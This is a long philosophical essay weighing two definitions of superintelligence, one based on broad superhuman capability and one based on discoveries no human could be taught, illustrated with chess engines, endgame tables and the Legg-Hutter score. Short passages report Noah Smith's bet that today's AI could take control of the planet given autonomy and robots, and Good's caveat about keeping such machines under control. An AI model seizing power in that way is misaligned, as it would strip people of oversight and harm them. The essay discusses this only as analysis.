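# Should superintelligence be defined by discoveries that no human could be taught?

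## What the two definitions say and where they disagree

Superintelligence, often written ASI (artificial superintelligence), usually means machine intelligence beyond that of humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition quoted in *Superintelligence* by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala. Most people who use the word still mean something close to that. A rival proposal reserves the word for a machine whose discoveries people could not follow even with the best teaching.

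Under the *capability definition*, a system is superintelligent if it performs better than people at nearly every task that takes thought. Under the *understanding definition*, a system is superintelligent if it makes discoveries that no human could be taught to understand. A discovery is *teachable* if at least one person can come to understand it, given a stated amount of time, help and tools, so a theorem that only a dozen specialists ever master is still teachable.

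The two definitions disagree about the following invented case. Suppose a laboratory switches on a machine in January, and by December it has done all the science that the world's researchers would have done without it over the next hundred years. It outperforms people by as wide a margin in law, engineering and business. It also writes textbooks on its discoveries. The material is hard, but over the following decades students work through it, pass examinations on it with the machine switched off, and extend it, until every discovery has been understood by at least one of them.

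Under the capability definition, this machine is clearly superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a demanding version of this standard, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The machine's century of progress in a year is ten times the speed-up the report requires, though the comparison is loose because the report considers one problem at a time and the invented case covers all of science. Under the understanding definition, the machine is not superintelligent, because people could be taught everything it found. Someone who prefers the capability definition will find this verdict perverse, given how far the machine left everyone behind, but a defender of the understanding definition can reply that human researchers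 would have made the same discoveries by themselves, only later.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A program might only prove theorems in one area of algebra, yet prove one that no mathematician could ever learn to understand. It would meet the understanding definition as stated here but fail the capability definition because its abilities are too narrow.

### Narrow systems, chess engines and endgame tables

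A *narrow system* performs well in only one field, while a general system can do many kinds of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as its prime example of a narrow system. Such programs outplay people at chess but cannot apply that ability to anything else. Genewein and colleagues do not count a narrow system as superintelligent, however strong it is.

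Chess still matters to the dispute because machines have outplayed the best humans since the mid-2000s and people still study the machines' games. Chess computing covers two quite different things. One is the *chess engine*, a program that chooses moves, such as Stockfish, AlphaZero or Leela Chess Zero. It looks ahead through possible continuations, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays the move it rates best. The estimates can be wrong, so a better engine can beat it.

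An *endgame table* is a database of the perfect result and best moves for every chess position with only a few pieces left (seven or fewer in the tables completed so far). A computer works these out exhaustively by going backwards from every possible checkmate. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* has a scale of performance within a single field that separates these tables from modern chess engines. An engine is "strongly superhuman", meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, while a table is "optimal", since nothing could do better.

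### Finding, predicting, checking and understanding

People who say that a machine's work is "beyond us" may mean any of several human inabilities. We can distinguish these using a single chess move as an example.

Suppose an engine is playing White against a grandmaster. Black's king has castled, and a bishop next to it guards the surrounding dark squares. Little seems to be happening there. The engine gives up a rook for that bishop, which players usually count as a loss of about two pawns. Twenty moves later, White's queen and remaining bishop have come in on the dark squares, and Black resigns.

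To *find* the move, the grandmaster would have to come up with it from White's side. Suppose that, given the position and an hour, the grandmaster would notice the trade and dismiss it.

To *predict* the move is to name it before the engine plays it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a player who cannot find such moves cannot reliably predict them either. The grandmaster can still be almost certain of losing without foreseeing how. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the odds that an observer would have given to Deep Blue's possible moves. RandomBlue's individual moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, but the observer expects to beat RandomBlue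 and lose to Deep Blue. Failing to predict a machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine is any good. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them because it searches among options they handle badly.

To *check* the move is to establish that it is correct, which doesn't require knowing why it works. The grandmaster can have a second engine evaluate it, or have engines play a few hundred games from the position with the trade and without it. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describes researchers using engines in this way to estimate the quality of every move in a game, as Strittmatter and colleagues did in 2020 with 125 years of professional tournaments. An engine's evaluation is strong evidence but not proof. If there were seven or fewer pieces on the board, an endgame table would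 prove whether the move is correct.

To *understand* the move is to see that it works because the bishop was the only piece defending the dark squares and Black's extra rook had no open line.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry observed that somebody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations on paper. This would take an absurdly long time, and the person would still have no idea why the moves were right. The Alignment Forum entry *strong uncontainability* dismisses a similar exercise as trivial: following rules on paper to simulate another mind that understands. The understanding definition has to exclude this exercise too, or nearly anything would count as within human reach.

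The same entry gives a good example of something a person could learn but would not discover. A person from the 10th century, asked how to cool a house, may suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but will not suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, the person would have no reason to expect the device to work until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. The device would then start to make sense to the person, whereas no explanation would help a chimpanzee understand it. A commenter replying to davidmanheim in *davidmanheim's shortform* made the corresponding claim about superintelligence, that its inventions might astonish people who could still come to understand them with a teacher.

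A machine that made a century's worth of discoveries in a year would produce results that scientists could not have predicted, or found as quickly. People could still learn them, just as students now learn 20th-century science that no one in the 10th century could have predicted. The capability definition depends mostly on what people can find or do compared with the machine, while the understanding definition depends mostly on what they can understand once the machine has finished.

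### What counts as understanding

Here, a person understands a discovery if they can explain why it holds, apply it to new cases and tell when it would fail. A grandmaster who understands the rook trade can explain what the bishop was doing, try the idea in a different opening, and avoid it when Black can exchange queens, because the weak squares then matter much less and the extra rook matters more.

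This working meaning follows several philosophers' view that understanding involves abilities beyond assent to a true statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate which changes to one part will affect the others. The entry also discusses Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, who reply that abilities don't distinguish understanding from knowledge, because ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. Their objection matters little here, because the abilities serve as a way to recognise understanding and need not be unique to it. Asking people whether they understand would be a worse test, since the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not.

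Memorising does not pass the test, because a club player who learned the engine's next twenty moves by heart could play them perfectly only until the opponent tried something else. Memorising the explanation is no better if Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, is right that understanding requires a person to grasp a correct explanation and not merely possess it.

Accepting a claim on trust doesn't amount to understanding it either. In an example from Alison Hills, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. Such a person can repeat the reason but can't use it. A player who gives up the rook because Stockfish recommends it understands the move no better. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make a similar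 point about mathematics in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They say that somebody can go through every step of a proof and be sure of the result without knowing why it is true, which is closer to hearing it from a reliable source than to grasping it.

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) discusses a short proof by the mathematician Don Zagier that shows how wide the gap can be even when no machine is involved. It proves that every prime number *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, as 13 = 9 + 4. Zagier considers all triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. He gives a rule that pairs these triples off and leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* pairs them off differently. Since the number is odd, the swap must leave at least one triple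 unchanged, which means that *y* = *z* and therefore *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². For *p* = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last gives 3² + 2².

Checking this takes very little mathematics, but Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians who can easily verify the proof struggle to understand it, because nothing in it explains why anyone would think of those triples or that first pairing rule. They quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps in a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another". *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) gives a more practical sign of understanding. It says that a learner who can reason about a machine-checked proof can find where an assumption enters and adapt the step when the assumption changes. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 raises the same problem as Zagier's proof on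 a larger scale. The result is beyond doubt, but a full exposition for human readers is still in preparation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) coins the term "understanding debt" for this gap.

Explaining something to a person does not guarantee that they will understand it in this sense. A teacher can explain diabetes clearly and some of the class will still not see what the teacher sees. It is therefore hard to establish that no human could be taught a discovery, since a failed lesson may only mean that the teacher was poor or that the students lacked the background. Successful teaching is still a useful test. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. This condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a machine might understand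 something and be unable to teach it. If a machine met the understanding definition, people might check its unteachable discoveries, but they could not use this test to learn whether the machine understood them.

### What kind of dispute this is

Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "superintelligent". *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* calls chess programs "superintelligent narrow AIs", which is a contradiction in terms by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. Two people could agree about everything the century-in-a-year machine did, and about everything students later learned from it, and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Using a separate word for each definition would end that disagreement.

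The understanding definition requires that some discoveries be beyond human understanding, and it is unclear whether any are. A post by davidmanheim says that superintelligence may be bounded, so that people can mostly follow it as they follow AlphaZero's games, or it may scale to levels that are impossible to understand. The post leaves open whether "heights of creation inaccessible to human minds" is a coherent idea. If every discovery is teachable, nobody can build a machine that meets the understanding definition, but the capability definition would be unaffected.

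People who agreed on that could still disagree about which threshold matters. A government planning for lost jobs or new weapons needs to know when machines outperform people, and the century-in-a-year machine would upend its plans long before students had learned its discoveries from textbooks. Heidari and Mohseni worry instead about a society that can use scientific results but can no longer explain, challenge or correct them. Much of that worry depends on whether the textbooks can be written at all.

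## Superintelligence as general ability beyond that of people

The first well-known capability definition comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, used the definition to argue that such machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who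 quote the passage often leave out this condition, but Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes it.

Good's definition requires more than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same intelligence explosion, and the word "all" in his definition matters to the argument only because it includes design. The argument also doesn't depend on whether people could understand the later machines, whose principles Good declined to guess.

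### Bostrom's definitions

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires superiority in "practically every field", whereas Good required it in every intellectual activity. This is the 1997 definition quoted earlier. The fields include "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", so a machine that was only very good at calculation would not qualify. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on (a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as intellects, partly because they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

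In his 2014 book, Bostrom redefined a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". This definition is easier to apply than one based on being "smarter", because an observer can measure performance. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom again compares superintelligences with the ablest people, writing that they "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". In a public lecture, Wilks (2019) noted that Bostrom concedes this is vague, and explained that the definition mentions many domains in order to exclude narrow systems. Bostrom's example of a narrow system is Deep Fritz, a chess program that beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 but does not qualify as a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess.

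In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) illustrates the "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition with a chart of 20 domains, in 17 of which the superintelligence exceeds human performance. Sotos uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Some people call such programs "narrow superintelligences", a phrase Sotos rejects because it corrupts the meaning that Good and Bostrom gave "superintelligence".

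Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives general readers much the same definition as Bostrom's. Bostrom later distinguished faster, collective and qualitatively better forms of superintelligence. The qualitatively better form is closest to the understanding definition.

### A ladder in place of a threshold

A single threshold gives no way to describe a machine still below it. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix this in *Levels of AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. *Levels of AGI* rates a system's performance separately from its breadth, so every level has a narrow and a general version.

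| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
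| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero |

A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better or worse on the rest. Morris and colleagues reserve the name ASI for a general system at level 5. They can therefore call Stockfish superhuman without calling it superintelligent, and rate a chatbot at level 1 or 2 without implying anything about when it will reach level 5. They also suggest that an ASI might have abilities that people lack, such as communicating with animals.

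### The Legg-Hutter score

A ladder like this still leaves open how to add up performance on very different tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a mathematical answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a number, the *Legg-Hutter score*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

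Here π is the agent, which may be a program or a person. An environment, μ, is a set of rules that determine what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it gets. The goal is part of the environment, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

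K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. We multiply each result by its weight, and Σ means that we add up the products. The total is Υ, the Greek letter upsilon.

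Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs to simplify the arithmetic. A chess program plays perfectly but is nearly useless at everything else. A generalist is mediocre at chess and fairly good at the other two tasks.

| Task | Program length | Weight | Chess program | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeating pattern | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
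| Getting out of a maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The chess program scores (1/2 × 0.1) + (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/8 × 1.0) = 0.2. The generalist scores (1/2 × 0.7) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.4) = 0.55. Perfect chess adds only 0.125 to the program's score, which is the most that task can add. The generalist would also win if all three tasks counted equally, but by less, with an average of 0.57 against 0.4.

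Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can calculate K for every environment. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also impossible to run. It would consider every computable environment it might be in, at first favour the simpler ones, revise the probabilities as it made observations, and always take the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine.

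They still find the score useful as background. It places intelligence on a continuum with AIXI at the top, and the human level has no special status in the formula. They therefore think loose descriptions of AGI and ASI are good enough, as long as the two are far apart.

### DeepMind's 2026 standard

Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is level 2 on Morris's ladder. They define an ASI as a system with "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". This resembles Bostrom's definition, but an ASI in their DeepMind report has to beat large groups of experts, whereas Morris's top level requires a system to beat every individual.

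The tens of thousands of experts in the standard described earlier are roughly equivalent to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They have ten years to work on a problem but only the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI has to do better than they would, and faster, on virtually any problem people care about. If the group's best result would come from one brilliant member or a small team, the ASI has to beat that result.

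Bostrom's 1997 definition ruled out collectives, but a modern AI model can run as millions of copies at once, and it is unclear whether those are one system or many. Comparing groups avoids this question. Genewein and colleagues let a single ASI consist of millions of copies and set a correspondingly higher standard.

The date is there because a standard based on "what humans can do" keeps moving as people's tools and education improve. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts limited to the technology of 2010 could not do that in ten years. The experts could still build lesser tools, which makes the standard harder to meet than it first looks. If the task were to play good chess, for example, tens of thousands of experts would presumably spend the decade writing a chess engine, and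 the ASI would have to beat the engine.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. A chess equivalent would be letting a grandmaster overrule Stockfish at will and seeing whether the pair did any better than Stockfish alone. They set this definition aside partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, since people may still improve an AI's results long after it has surpassed them. It also wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if they had no thinking left to contribute, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find useful.

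Neither version requires that people be unable to follow what the machine finds. For example, one test for ASI, which the report borrows from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. Genewein and colleagues connect this test with the philosopher Margaret Boden's idea of transformative creativity, which means creating a new way of thinking and not just finding something new within an old one. They suggest that such creativity may be the hallmark of an ASI. General relativity was a new way of thinking, but universities teach it to undergraduates, so a machine could pass Hassabis's test without meeting the understanding definition.

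The report also discusses a hypothesis under which this might be the usual outcome. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, argues that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that people have not already formed. If so, a single AI might never get beyond human ideas, but a large enough group of AIs might still outperform any group of people by working faster and remembering more. Such a group would be superintelligent under the capability definition while using only concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an open question.

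### The case for defining superintelligence by ability

One advantage of these definitions is that people can test for ability. We can find out whether a chess engine is better than grandmasters by having them play each other. Similar contests work for programming, forecasting and diagnosing illness, without anyone having to establish what a human could learn with a better teacher and another twenty years of study.

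The advantage shrinks towards the top of the scale. Genewein and colleagues admit that benchmarks based on their own standard would be "completely impractical", since each would need a huge number of experts and a very long time. Nobody has worked out how to design a finite test of *general* superhuman ability, as opposed to a collection of separate tests. One proposal is to have AI systems compete with each other or set each other problems. Another is to give them an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, although the results would be slow and hard to interpret. For now, tests can show that a system beats people at many particular things, but concluding that it beats them at "virtually all" takes judgement.

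Ability also comes in degrees, so these definitions can track progress. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten measures, including planning, memory and the ability to improve themselves. It combines the ratings with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so uneven ratings lower the overall score. With equal weights, the chess program in the toy example would drop from an average of 0.4 to about 0.22, while the generalist would hardly change, at 0.55. A system that scored zero on any one measure would score zero overall. The understanding definition, at least in its simple form, can't track progress this way, because a machine either has made an unteachable discovery or has not.

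The most important advantage of this definition is probably that ability determines what a machine can do in the world. Good's intelligence explosion depends on how well machines design other machines. The economic effects depend on how much work machines can do, and Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility of a century's worth of economic growth in a decade. Neither depends on whether people could eventually understand the machine's designs.

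But if the point is to track consequences, it is less obvious why the ability must be general. Sotos argues that the nearer danger is a malicious person using savant software to engineer a microbe, since such people already exist and the software doesn't need to be good at anything else. A superintelligence must excel in nearly every domain, including biology, so software with only the biological skill should arrive no later. This is a reason to care about ability, but it makes the term "superintelligence" less useful.

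### Whether ability lies on a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that, contrary to the usual picture, no line runs from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They recommend abandoning all three categories.

Part of their complaint is that "human level" is a poor landmark. It shifts, because people tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. It is also vague, because there is no correct way to weigh one ability against another. One person could list every kind of mental task, decide how much each should count, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while another could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different number.

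If we swap the weights in the toy example, so that chess counts for 1/2 and continuing a pattern for 1/8, the chess program scores 0.54 and the generalist 0.44. Legg and Hutter's weights are less arbitrary, since they come from the lengths of programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with chess as a built-in command, chess would be one of the simplest environments. The choice of language makes only a limited difference in theory, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it might matter in practice. They also point out that two agents with similar scores can be good at quite different things.

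Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that "general intelligence" may not be a single thing. Picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very sophisticated processing, but there is little reason to think they draw on one underlying capacity. In people, a high IQ score may go along with other abilities, but a language model can get the same score without having them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence" because AI's strengths and weaknesses come in combinations we are not used to. An image classifier may be right about almost everything and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

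A defender of the capability definition can accept nearly all of this. If a machine does better than people at *every* task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. In the toy example, a system that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 would beat both the chess program and the generalist under any weights that gave each task some importance. Weights matter only when the results are mixed, and "virtually all" does allow some mixed results. A critic could insist that the three domains missing from Sotos's chart are the ones that count, or divide them into fifty smaller ones. This vagueness is real, but it affects borderline cases, and the century-in-a-year machine is not one of them.

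Fixing the date at 2010 partly resolves the complaint about shifting standards, because the standard no longer rises as people get better tools. But people can still change their minds about which tasks take intelligence.

The remaining disagreement is about the future. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep having weaknesses that people lack for as long as its architecture differs from ours, so a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything is unlikely to appear soon. Genewein and colleagues accept that progress may be uneven, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because it will have reached the human level at its worst tasks last. They would not call a system ASI until it had almost closed the remaining gaps. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, that could take a long time, and there would be no agreed name for the extremely powerful machines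 that existed in the meantime.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues object to using humans as the model of generality in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They hold that humans are bad at chess, for example, and that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards. A program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult to write.

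Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would not matter if it were true, because real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. There is a similar disagreement about what people can understand, and the answer depends just as much on how much time and help they are allowed.

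Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed replacement for AGI. Such a system "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also take on useful tasks that people cannot do at all. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills, so it does not have to start with all of them. Its proponents think this makes the definition easier to test than one based on performance, which requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

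They also argue that truly general ability is impossible, relying mainly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best for every problem. They reason that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, and so reject the Legg-Hutter definition as unfeasible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem applies when all possible problems count equally, whereas the Legg-Hutter score gives them unequal weights. In the toy example, the first three tasks carry 7/8 of the weight, so if the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, all other computable tasks share at most 1/8. An agent can therefore score well while failing at nearly all tasks. The argument is weaker still against DeepMind's definition of ASI, which covers only tasks of human interest.

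The objection to using humans as the standard works better against AGI than against superintelligence. If the aim is to build a general mind, copying the range of human abilities may well be too modest a goal. But a definition of superintelligence requires a system to surpass people, which doesn't assume that people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues also compare systems with people when they require a system to exceed humans at whatever is important. Their definition differs mainly in judging a system by what it can quickly learn to do instead of what it can already do, and someone who prefers the capability definition could adopt that change without giving up much.

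### Whether superintelligence is already here

Some people think today's machines already qualify as superintelligent, despite the gaps in their abilities. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an early 2026 essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, republished by Asia Times. Smith argues that computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades but lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise patterns. Once AI could do those things about as well as a person, he argues, the combination exceeded what any person could do, because an AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once, and work on a proof without getting tired or bored.

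Smith grants that AI is still worse than people at some things, but people are also worse than animals at some things. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, yet nobody concludes from this that people aren't truly intelligent.

The essay's evidence is already dated, and newer results mostly favour Smith. It relied on about a hundred of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that AI had helped to mark as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. Genewein and colleagues list newer cases in which AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated half a million lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Even so, they describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet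 general enough to be AGI, let alone ASI.

A reader of Noahpinion, Smith's newsletter, raised a simpler objection. A scientist had written in to agree with Smith after working on a project with an AI for months. The reader asked why the scientist would be working at all if the AI were superintelligent. This objection is close to the human obsolescence test and is open to the same reply, that a person can have something to add to a machine that far surpasses them. Clifford Sosin, quoted in a later Noahpinion post, thinks, however, that superintelligence has arrived and that most people failed to notice because the change was incremental.

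Smith's claim is false by the definitions in this section, even if Smith's own description of AI is right. Smith thinks AI reasons about as well as a fairly smart person and may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgement, taste or conversation. Bostrom's 1997 definition requires a superintelligence to far exceed the best human brains in fields that include general wisdom and social skills. If Smith's forecast is right, AI may never meet that definition, however much mathematics it does.

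Yet Smith also bets that today's AI could defeat humanity and take control of the planet if it had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. The bet may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on AI being better than people at choosing a restaurant. Humans took over the planet without outdoing chimpanzees at everything, and a machine might likewise become more powerful than people without surpassing them in "virtually all domains".

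## Superintelligence as discoveries no human could be taught

No well-known author seems to have defined superintelligence outright as the ability to make discoveries that no human could be taught. The definition combines ideas from several people who were mostly arguing about something else, and it should not be attributed to any of them.

### Views close to the understanding definition

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, but is not necessarily faster or better at the tasks they can do. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares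 becoming more intelligent with becoming a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

The century-in-a-year machine needs only speed and numbers, because it finds what human researchers would have found anyway. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, the quality form is the closest to the understanding definition, and he explains it by comparing people with other animals. But the quality form concerns what a system can do, and people can understand things they could never have done. A commenter in the reading group mentions Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that would specialise in modelling computer code, much as our visual cortex specialises in visual scenes. A machine with one might notice a bug that no programmer would ever have found, and then explain it to a programmer in five minutes.

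*Quality superintelligence*, a short online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, describes such a system as "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a typical human mind. This description leaves open what the difference in quality is, and the understanding definition gives one possible answer.

The reading group also discussed whether quality is only a matter of speed. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so a quality superintelligence might only be doing what people could do by hand, much faster. One reply was that a monkey with an unimaginably fast computer would want bananas but wouldn't know how to use the computer to get them. Another was that a faster machine speeds up every task by the same proportion, while a better method can make an impractically slow task quick. The understanding definition avoids this argument because it already doesn't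 count following steps on paper as understanding.

Bostrom also says that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually build the others. People may have some indirect reach too, if they can build a quality superintelligence, but building a machine that understands something doesn't give them that understanding.

The January 2025 post by davidmanheim mentioned earlier gives an example of each of its two possibilities. An AI that designed cities might stay within what people can follow, because a city that baffled its residents would be a bad city. An AI composer might go beyond what people can follow by writing music that sounds to us like static but has a brilliant structure no human brain could take in. Someone replied that people could still detect the structure indirectly, by seeing whether other algorithms could predict or compress the static. The poster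 then gave up the music example and asked whether important problems have solutions that only a superintelligence could understand. Both possibilities count as superintelligence in the post, but the understanding definition includes only AI that goes beyond what people can follow.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, comes nearest to defining superintelligence by discoveries that no human could be taught. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he uses "superintelligent AI" for AI that exceeds us in cognitive ability roughly as much as we exceed ants. Such an AI would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that fit our concepts awkwardly at best. Conitzer points out that no human can give a true example, since any option a human describes is one that a human has thought of. *What can we know about that which we cannot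 even imagine?* (2022) discusses the same difficulty more generally.

Conitzer therefore imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans find killing anteaters satisfying, so they farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards. In another, a fungus is killing the colonies. The humans work out the cause but may only take actions that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away but cannot use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse.

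The stories show what it would be like to be on the wrong side of such a gap, but they are not evidence that one could exist above us. The lack of true examples isn't evidence either, because we would have none whether or not such a gap could exist. An option that nobody could have dreamed of may also be easy to teach. Arbital describes a similar category of strategies, ones that we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance", but its example is the air conditioner, which is teachable. The related entry on *strong uncontainability* ends with the understanding definition in the form of a question. Might a superintelligence have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee?

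Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of controlling AI, comes closest in wording. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls an AI's decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He argues that superintelligent systems would make such decisions but doesn't define superintelligence by them.

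### A more precise definition

To apply the understanding definition, we have to choose a group of people P, a budget B of time and help, and a test of understanding T. We can then state it as follows:

A system is superintelligent if it finds a correct result on which everyone in the group P would fail the test T, whatever teaching they received within the limit B.

In logical notation, this is ∃*r* ∀*h* ∈ P ∀*m* ∈ B ¬Pass(*h*, *m*, *r*), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". The two "for every" symbols mean that a result is teachable if even one person passes after one course. However many attempts fail, another person or another course might have succeeded.

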